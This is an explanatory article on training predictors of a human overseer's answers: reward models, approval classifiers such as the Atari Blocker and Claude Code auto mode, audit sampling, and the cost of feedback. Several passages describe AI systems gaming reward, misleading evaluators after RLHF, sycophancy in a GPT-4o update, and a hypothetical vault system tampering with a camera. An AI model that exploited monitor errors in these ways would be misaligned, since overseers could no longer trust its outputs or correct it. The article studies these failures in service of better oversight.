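# Replacing Most Questions to a Human Overseer with a Model That Predicts the Overseer's Answers

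## How predicted answers save an overseer's time

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a sequence of actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, or moving a robot's joints. Some of these actions require a person's judgment because nobody can write down in advance everything that would be acceptable. The *overseer* is the person or group who makes that judgment. In the simplest arrangement, the agent stops and asks the overseer at every doubtful step. This works for an agent with a few dozen doubtful steps a day but not for one with thousands, and it is hopeless in training, where an agent may take millions of steps before it becomes useful. One remedy is to collect a modest number of the overseer's answers, train a second model, called a *predictor*, to predict the answers to other cases, and ask the overseer about only a small share of them.

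Past some point, asking an overseer more questions makes the answers worse. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual setting in which it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers faced dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approved 97% of the prompts. Most commands are routine, so most of those approvals were probably right. To learn how many were careful, the company had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and the vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were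 not working on their own projects, but that would not easily explain the decline within a session.

### The loop

The solution is a loop with the same steps whether the agent plays a video game or manages a company's servers.

1. The overseer judges a starting set of cases. A case might be a proposed command together with the request that led to it, or a pair of short video clips from which the overseer picks the better.
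2. Engineers fit a predictor to these answers, adjusting the model's parameters until its output for each case comes close to what the overseer answered.
3. The predictor handles new cases as they arise, at the price of a little computing and no human time.
4. The overseer goes on judging a small share of the new cases, at least some of them drawn at random.
5. Engineers compare these answers with the predictions, add them to the stock, and fit the predictor again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for as long as the agent is at work.

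A *fresh answer* is a new judgment by the overseer rather than a predicted one, and the *query rate* is the share of cases that get a fresh answer. The cases drawn at random make up the *audit sample*, which is used to check and retrain the predictor. If a team in a hurry drops step 4 because the predictor seems to work without it, the team loses the fresh answers, which are the only evidence that the predictor does work.

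All of this assumes that a model can learn a person's judgment from examples. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They reasoned that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning had already picked up other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples. They also assumed that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. An overseer who cannot do a backflip, or program a robot to do one, can still recognize a good one in a few seconds. Where that holds, the overseer can answer quickly, and the answers can guide an agent through work that the overseer could not do.

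### Training an agent and gating its actions

Engineers put predicted answers to work in two places, during training and at run time.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the behavior that earned more. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but tidying a kitchen or answering a letter comes with no score, and there are too many attempts for a person to score them all. A *reward model* predicts the scores instead. Leike and colleagues described this as separating the "What?" from the "How?", because the reward model learns what the user wants and the agent learns how to get it. This saves time because the user only has to teach the reward model what they want. If the agent learned directly from the user's feedback, the user would have to comment on every interaction, and agents of this kind could take weeks of play to learn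 one Atari game. The separation also makes failures easier to diagnose, because engineers can check separately whether the reward model's scores fail to match what the user wants or the agent has failed to learn what the reward model rewards.

An *approval predictor* answers yes or no to each action an agent proposes at run time, and only approved actions go through. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built an early one for three Atari games. They defined certain events as catastrophic, such as the agent's paddle coming near the bottom of the screen in Pong. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The team then trained a small image-recognition network, the Blocker, on the human's decisions. They tuned it to risk blocking harmless actions rather than allow catastrophic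 ones, put it in the human's place, and ran the game at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. In Pong and Space Invaders, it stopped every catastrophe while the agent still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, the Blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not reach the goal of zero.

In that design, the agent also received a reward penalty for each blocked action, so the same predictor both blocked the agent's actions and trained it. The human stopped overseeing the agent permanently once the Blocker did well on held-out data. No one audited a sample of its later decisions, though the researchers suggested further periods of human oversight for when the agent's behavior began to shift.

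Approval predictors are now an everyday product. In August 2026 Anthropic made one, auto mode, the default for many users of Claude Code. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had mostly approved, and it hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver. It works differently from the Blocker. A language model checks the user's messages and the proposed action against written rules, and nobody fits it to that user's past approvals. It is still a predictor, because it has to estimate whether the user's request covers the action, but the first two steps of the loop happen when the rules are written and tested.

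A single error can do more harm in an approval predictor than in a reward model. One wrong approval can let an agent delete a database. A reward model gives so many scores that one wrong score hardly matters, but a mistake that recurs in the same kind of case does harm because the agent will learn from it.

### Early proposals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed acting on predicted approval in a December 2014 essay, before these systems existed. The essay also appears as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a former website for explanatory writing. In it, an agent called Arthur estimates how an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh "doesn't actually rate actions", so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action after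 hours of thought, even when Hugh could not spare a second for the decision. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two allows. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh believes are good.

In 2014, Christiano was concerned mainly with what a powerful agent would be trying to do, and only secondarily with saving labor. He hoped that approval-directed agents would fail more mildly than agents built to pursue a goal. If Hugh rated actions lazily, Arthur would behave listlessly, and someone would soon notice. But a small example in his essay shows the whole process of replacing questions with predictions. Christiano had written a function to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and its rule of thumb performed poorly. He could instead have labeled some examples "use method A" or "use method B", trained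 a model to predict his choice, and let it decide when to use A, when to use B, and when to ask him for more examples. When the stakes are high, he added, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur's prediction is correct, so that Arthur will also consult him when it wrongly believes it knows the answer.

A follow-up, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, describes a system that, 99% of the time, simply takes the action its learner proposes. The other 1% of the time, a second learner may challenge the proposal, and if it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge. Training uses only the scored actions, so the learner comes to choose every action as if the operator were about to judge it. The operator sees at most 1% of what the system does, but each review may be slow because Christiano expected the operator to use other AI systems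 to help find faults.

An overseer cannot answer one large batch of questions and be done, because judgments of behavior are harder to reuse than image labels. Once people have labeled a set of pictures, any number of models can learn from the same labels. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explained the difference using the example of a system that answers questions in ordinary language. If people wrote model answers in advance, every acceptable answer that differed from the written one would count as wrong, and the system would learn to imitate people even where it might have found a clearer way to answer. If people score the system's actual answers instead, the scores apply only to that system at that stage of its training, because a different system, or the same system a week later, gives different answers. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the human ratings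 and using it to train the question-answering system, with both kinds of training going on in parallel. He also saw an advantage in asking people which of two answers is better, because the meaning of a score such as 7 out of 10 has to change as the system improves, while a comparison between two answers remains usable.

In 2016 Christiano named the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent goes through N training episodes and receives feedback on only F of them. He suggested measuring the total resources used as N + 1000F, so that an episode with feedback counts about a thousand times as much as one without. For an agent that trains on 100,000 episodes, the total is 100.1 million with feedback on all of them and 1.1 million with feedback on 1%. With feedback on 100 episodes, the total is 200,000, half from human feedback and half from computing. Reducing the number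 of questions further can at most halve that total. The weight of 1,000 is only a convention, but a similar point exists for any ratio between the price of human time and the price of computing.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the loop to far harder tasks than researchers had previously taught from human feedback. The true score was hidden from the agent. A person watched two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. While the agent practiced and learned from predicted rewards, the person received new pairs of clips from the agent's recent behavior, and the reward model was adjusted to fit all the comparisons so far.

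A comparison contains no number, so the team needed a rule to get from choices to rewards. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. If r(A) is the reward that the model assigns to clip A, added up over the length of the clip, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the overseer picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the overseer's actual choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the overseer's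 choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the overseer picks A and 1.31 if the overseer picks B. A surprising answer therefore changes the rewards more than an expected one.

People sometimes press the wrong button even in obvious cases, so the team assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss. This lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. Under the plain formula, a wide enough gap in reward would make a contrary answer practically impossible.

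On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons per task came close to one that learned from the true score. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned something on most of them, and in Enduro, a driving game, it did better than an agent trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car. On Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Agents also learned behaviors for which no score existed. For example, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

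*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, so each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Humans judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In the Atari experiments, for example, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 time steps, about half a percent of the 50 million on which the agent trained. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for the same run cost about $25. Since the two costs were similar, it concludes that further cuts in the number of questions were already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion applied to games, where untrained contractors answered in about four seconds. An expert who reviews a change to a company's software costs far more and takes far longer.

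*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, applied the same formula to a language model with nine billion parameters. Its method updated both the language model and its reward model after every batch of 64 prompts, and directed questions toward comparisons where the reward model's predictions were uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the result that an older procedure reached with 200,000. In the older procedure, engineers collect all the choices first, then fit the reward model, and then train the language model. However, the choices in this study came from a larger reward model instead of a human overseer. Google had trained that model on real human feedback, and it generated its choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The tenfold saving therefore applies to an overseer whose choices follow the formula exactly, and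 real people's choices follow it less closely.

### The arithmetic of a month

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day that need review, and each takes one minute to judge. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If a model predicts the overseer's answers instead, the overseer might judge 3,000 cases at the start, which takes 50 hours, and then audit a 2% sample. The audit comes to 200 cases a day, which one person can judge in 3.3 hours, less than half a shift.

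Over 30 days the agent makes 300,000 decisions. The overseer gives 3,000 answers at the start and 6,000 in audits, 9,000 in all, which is 0.03 human answers per decision. In hours it is 150 against 5,000. For any other case, the number of human answers per decision is

q + S / n

where q is the query rate, S the number of starting answers and n the number of decisions so far. The second term shrinks as the agent keeps working. After a month it contributes 0.01 to the total of 0.03; after a year it contributes less than 0.001, and the cost is practically the audit alone.

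After about 3,060 decisions, the scheme has saved as much of the overseer's time as it has used. This agent reaches that point within the first third of its first day, while an agent that makes 20 decisions a day would need five months. For small jobs, asking the overseer directly takes less of their time, unless many agents share one predictor.

The calculation also assumes that 3,000 answers are enough to learn from, which depends on how many of them are examples of what the predictor must catch. Saunders and colleagues calculated the human time needed for their Blocker by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations for each catastrophe seen, and the number of catastrophes the predictor needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which makes a little over four hours. The time was so short because an untrained agent causes catastrophes often. Once the agent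 had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. The agent with 10,000 decisions a day presents the same problem. If one decision in a thousand is unacceptable, the starting set contains about three bad examples, and the audit finds one more every five days. Without a way to narrow the search, the overseer would have to judge 120,000 cases to find 120 bad ones, which would take 2,000 hours.

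Even where the starting answers suffice, the calculation leaves out the predictor's errors, changes over time, and agents that learn to exploit the errors. It treats predicted answers as equal to real ones, but when Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% of them through. Answers can also become less useful as the agent's behavior changes, people give it different work, and overseers change their minds. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but never tried to score any. An agent that learns from reward may also find the cases that the predictor gets wrong and learn to repeat them, as happened with an early version of the Blocker in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay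 part of the first level, which earned more reward than going on to the second. The Blocker largely prevented such deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, a position so unlike the training examples that the Blocker let it die. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

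## Choosing which of the overseer's answers to predict

The loop starts from the overseer's answers, but the same case can get different answers depending on who judges it and how. Suppose an agent that runs a company's servers proposes to delete a folder of old log files. A busy engineer approves the request after a glance. Given twenty minutes to investigate, the same engineer would find that the billing system still reads one of those files, and would refuse. The company's written rules might allow the deletion only after a backup. A colleague who once lost a week's data might refuse on principle, and five engineers might vote three to two in favor.

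A predictor learns whichever of these answers its training data contains, and more data of the same kind only brings it closer to that answer. If it is trained on a million answers that the overseer gave after a glance, it will still approve the deletion, because a glance does not reveal the billing system.

| Answer to predict | Cost to collect | Errors it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | Seconds of a person's time; nothing extra where users already rate results | Whatever people miss at a glance; a liking for confident or flattering work |
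| Considered answer | Minutes to days, often an expert's | Whatever careful study still misses; with so few examples, the predictor also makes more errors of its own |
| Answer under written rules | Writing the rules, then teaching people to apply them | Gaps in the rules; words that people read differently |
| One person's answer | One judgment per case, all from the same person | That person's blind spots and bad days |
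| Pooled answer | Several judgments per case | Mistakes that most people share; the loss of minority views |

A team can combine these, for example by having three reviewers study each case under the same rules and taking the majority verdict.

### Quick answers and considered ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) separates fast judgments, which take about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones, which may involve research and discussion. In one example, a student is looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes mostly record fast judgments, but a lecture that seems useful at first can contain errors that only five hours of fact-checking would expose, and doing millions of such checks would be impractical.

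For the agent with 10,000 decisions a day, spending half an hour on each answer instead of a minute would raise the overseer's workload in the first month from 150 hours to 4,500, nearly as much as reviewing every decision for one minute. An overseer who wants the model to predict considered answers therefore has to manage with far fewer examples.

Evans and colleagues tested whether fast answers could make up for a shortage of slow ones. Volunteers judged, for instance, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final answer. The researchers trained models to predict the final answers. The best model had a mean squared error of 0.098 when the training data included all the final answers, and 0.114 when it included only 3% of them. Always guessing 50% gave an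 error of 0.138, so the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. However, it relied on other people's answers to the same question, which a predictor does not have for a new case. Fast and slow answers also differed less than the team had hoped, and the team concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground.

The team also gave one model the correct answers and had it predict that people would give those answers with full confidence. Its error was 0.216, far worse than always guessing 50%. This is partly because people are seldom fully confident, but the result still illustrates that predicting a person's answer is a different task from predicting the truth.

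Quick answers can also be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one chosen. People failed to object in 91% of these trials, and some defended the swapped response in detail. They may have forgotten which text they had picked, since the page no longer showed the two responses side by side, so the result does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. A more important result for training data is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%.

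Some answers may express no preference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent with a reward model fitted to people's answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who must rate something often do so without having a view, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A majority can therefore depend on people who contradict themselves, though the flips do not show which verdicts were right. Asking the same person the same question twice is an easy test, as long as the person's standards have not changed in between.

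### Why a perfect predictor repeats human mistakes

Careful study removes many errors, but not those the overseer cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. For each possible plan, it predicts what the vault's camera will show afterward. People judge some of these predicted videos, engineers train a model to predict the judgments, and the system searches for plans that the model predicts people will like.

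A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera can produce the same good video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. People would approve both plans, so a model that predicts their approval without error will predict approval for both.

The system itself must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The report therefore considers training a "reporter", an addition to the system that draws on this internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would supply the training answers for simple cases in which they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters could learn to give those answers:

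- The *direct translator* takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

Both reporters give the same answers in simple cases. When a plan is clever enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would produce the translator, because translating what the system already knows may be the most natural way to answer. But the two reporters fit the labels equally well if people label every case correctly, and the simulator fits better if people make a mistake, because it repeats the mistake.

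Researchers have looked for training signals that would distinguish the two. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a group of contest entries that use pairs of situations with identical camera footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened.

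A predictor of the overseer's answers is a human simulator by design. This is tolerable for most office and programming work, because a careful overseer can find out what an action did. More cameras and more attentive judges also help in the vault example, but Christiano and colleagues warn that these measures may fail against a system capable enough to plan around them.

### Training on approval that people give too easily

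In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect with real people. In one task, a language model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. The researchers knew the correct verdicts from untimed human readers and from full sets of program tests.

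The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general votes on chatbot responses. They had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how their students checked code. After training, people's approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved.

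| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two choices is worse than tossing a coin. The student evaluators did this badly even though they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

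Later work weakened the paper's claim that ordinary training produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages at all, so rewards could depend only on how an argument sounded, and the model could not learn to be right. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model, instead of staying near 50%. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one detail of the setup.

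Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. In programming, they found that the experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since people in a hurry cannot check long texts either. The evaluators' error rates still measure how often people misjudged real outputs, but they are probably much too high as an estimate of what happens in well-run training. They better fit a narrower case, in which overseers judge work without seeing the evidence for it and the predictor learns what sounds right.

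*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, but in a test about marketplace products the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users, even by validating their doubts, fueling their anger or urging them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety, compliance with its written rules and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down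 ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had to choose between quick and considered answers about the model. A small group of users tried it and appeared to like it, while some expert testers, who had spent far longer with it, said its behavior felt slightly off. The written rules discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI followed the users' answers and later called that the wrong decision. The update combined several changes, and the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

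### One overseer or many

If an agent works on one person's computer, that person's answers are the obvious ones to predict. An agent that serves millions of people needs either a predictor for each of them or some way to combine their answers. Combining answers works well when people disagree because of accidental errors, which tend to cancel out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements in the preference data they examined had other causes, such as underspecified requests or different tastes in response style.

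Pooling then means choosing a side. Suppose that 70% of users want brief replies, 70% want a formal tone and 70% want no jokes, with each preference independent of the others. A model that follows the majority on all three suits only 34% of users completely. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions together. The theorem applies to three or more options, so it matters for a reward model that ranks many possible responses. A majority vote between yes and no on a single action satisfies all the conditions, though it still overrules the minority.

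Averages can also hide disagreement about particular cases. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two groups of people who had judged the same items. The groups disagreed substantially on individual items, yet their judgments ranked six AI models in the same order. A company that only wants to know which model is best could use either group, but an approval predictor acts on one case at a time, so the choice of group affects which actions it approves.

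One remedy is to keep the disagreement in the data. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists four things a model can predict: a single agreed label, each person's label, each group's label, or the full spread of labels. A model that predicts the full spread could report that three of five engineers would approve deleting the log files, while one that predicts the majority label would report only "yes". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive speech. However, its dataset had only three labels per post, too few to distinguish a real difference in values from one person's misreading. That reward models are overconfident in the same way is still a hypothesis.

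Written rules, the other common remedy, settle some disagreements in advance, but only as far as people understand the words in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each rater can be consistent, so asking the same question twice would not reveal the problem. The rule has to specify which meaning applies.

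### Answers people gave and answers they would stand by

One reason to predict the answers an overseer actually gives is that anyone can compare the predictions with those answers and count the errors. Nobody can check a prediction of what the overseer would conclude after a week of study unless the overseer does the studying. Predicting actual answers also helps keep the overseer in charge. If the overseer rejects a deletion that the model predicted they would approve, the model was wrong. A model that predicts the overseer's ideal answers might still be right in that case, and its developers could blame the disagreement on the overseer's haste. Over time, such a model could overrule the person whose judgment it was supposed to represent.

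However, people do not stand by many of their quick answers. An engineer who learns about the billing system will take back the approval without feeling overruled. This matters more when a system acts on thousands of predictions without review. Evans and colleagues argue that an AI system that imitates human decisions at every step is promising only if those decisions are made after deliberation. Christiano's Arthur rests on the same idea, since it acts on how Hugh would rate an action after long thought.

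Much of the conflict disappears if a "considered" answer is the result of a procedure that someone actually carries out. For example, the overseer might spend half an hour on each of 200 cases, with access to the logs and a colleague's objections. The predictor then estimates what answer the same procedure would produce in every other case. Its errors can be counted by putting new cases through the procedure, and the overseer makes the final decision about which answer was right. Predictions of wiser answers than anyone ever gives remain impossible to check, and an agent should not act on them if the overseer objects.

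The remaining difficulty is that 200 considered answers may be too few to train on. The usual compromise is to add many quick answers. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model first on cheap, unreliable labels and then on accurate ones. They priced accurate labels at $1 and cheap ones at 10 cents, and looked for the best mix at each budget on three sets of questions about everyday situations and short texts.

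| Budget | Share of cheap labels in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At the smallest budget, there were too few accurate labels to teach the model the task. At the largest, buying cheap labels only left less money for accurate ones. In another test, larger models needed fewer accurate labels, which favors careful answers as models improve. But the cheap labels came from small language models rather than hurried people. If hurried people all miss the same thing, as they would with the log files, more quick answers make the predictor more confident in the mistake, and the careful answers have to correct it.

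A few careful answers can also help decide which quick ones to trust. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) began with about 155,000 votes from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 6,796 more reliable comparisons of answers in science, mathematics and programming. They trained a reward model on the votes, calculated how slightly changing each vote's weight would affect the model's error on the reliable comparisons, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process. On separate reliable comparisons, the average penalty, measured by the same logarithmic rule as in the Bradley–Terry example, fell by 15%, from about 0.68 with equal weights to 0.578. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.69, so the model had learned almost nothing useful for this purpose from the unweighted votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly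 reports that adding 12 million comparisons without any selection brought almost no improvement.

Driss and colleagues set aside another 6,796 reliable comparisons for testing. An overseer with only 200 careful answers must also hold some back, because every answer used to train the predictor or weight its data leaves one fewer for testing it.

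## Training a predictor from a small number of answers

A team with only a few hundred or a few thousand careful answers needs each one to teach the predictor as much as possible. How much the predictor learns depends largely on whether the overseer chooses between two outputs, scores one output, or describes its strengths and faults in writing. It also depends on whether the team puts these answers in a language model's prompt or trains the model on them, and on whether the model reasons in words before giving a verdict.

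### Comparisons, scores and written explanations

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are common because researchers assume people find them easier to give than scores. Comparisons also fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly. But according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), seeing two outputs side by side can magnify unimportant differences in tone or style, and people's comparisons can contradict one another, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores cannot form such a cycle, but an overseer who sees one output at a time may miss a small difference between two good ones. An approval predictor usually has no comparisons to learn from, because the agent proposes only one action. The overseer's yes or no is in effect a score with two possible values.

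A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits, but it carries less in practice because a judge who grades the same work twice rarely gives the same number. A written explanation can carry far more. When the engineer refuses to let the agent delete the old log files, a predictor that sees only the refusal might learn that deletions are bad, that this folder is special, or that the agent should not act at that hour. It would need many more answers to tell these apart. If the engineer adds that the billing system still reads one of the files, one answer is enough, and the predictor can apply it to other files that the billing system reads. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about training, which is that reducing a critique of several qualities to a single reward can lose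 useful information.

Explanations take time to write, though. If a verdict takes one minute and a written critique takes ten, 3,000 critiques take 500 hours instead of 50, and each critique has to improve the predictor as much as ten verdicts to justify the extra time. But an overseer who has spent half an hour studying a case can write down the reasons in three more minutes, which adds only 10% to the time.

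### Two tasks and a stand-in for the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much a predictor can learn from written feedback on work that experts can judge well but only in small quantities. Using a strong language model in place of a human expert let them find out what an agent could achieve with practically unlimited expert grading, which no human could have supplied.

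| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, and starting point for the predictor | Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba | Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project |
| Training tasks | 500 | About 300 |
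| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

For each story or plan, the expert wrote a detailed critique, deliberated about the score, and then gave a number from 0 to 100. These scores were somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times.

The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

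gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The starting score is the expert's average score for the agent's work before training. The score reached is that average after training with the predictor, and the best score is the average after training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. For stories, the gap between the starting and best scores was 39 points, so a method that raised the score by 31 points would recover about 80% of it.

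As a baseline, the researchers gave the predictor only the expert's grading instructions, then trained the agent on its scores. Within a few hundred steps the agent reached *overoptimization*, where the predictor's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall. Stopping at the last checkpoint before the expert's scores fell recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. Haiku 4.5 was evidently a much better judge than Qwen3-8B before it had learned anything from the expert.

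### Examples and rubrics in the prompt

The simplest way to use the expert's answers is to show them to the predictor. Ye and Benton tried this with complete gradings as examples and with rubrics, written guides to what a grader should look for and how many points to give. To produce a rubric for stories, the expert model read ten stories along with its own gradings and the predictor's, then wrote instructions meant to bring the predictor's gradings closer to its own. The researchers made 20 rubrics this way, checked each against 800 expert gradings, and averaged the predictor's scores under the best three. After every 50 steps of training, the expert graded 100 new stories. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, the researchers collected fresh gradings and made new rubrics.

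For stories, the rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings, about 50 times fewer than direct training had used. Nearly all the improvement came by the first revision of the rubrics. For research plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer gradings, but the stronger model used there had reached 39% without a rubric, so the rubrics gave it no benefit.

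Each rubric used only ten gradings. Most of the 3,000 gradings went toward choosing among rubrics and checking for overoptimization, so a team that counts only the examples in its prompt will badly underestimate how much expert time the method needs.

Using complete gradings as examples worked less well than using rubrics. With five gradings in the prompt, the predictor could agree closely with the expert at first, but the agent reached overoptimization sooner. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered around 35% of the gap but required about 5,000 gradings, and the same approach did not help with research plans.

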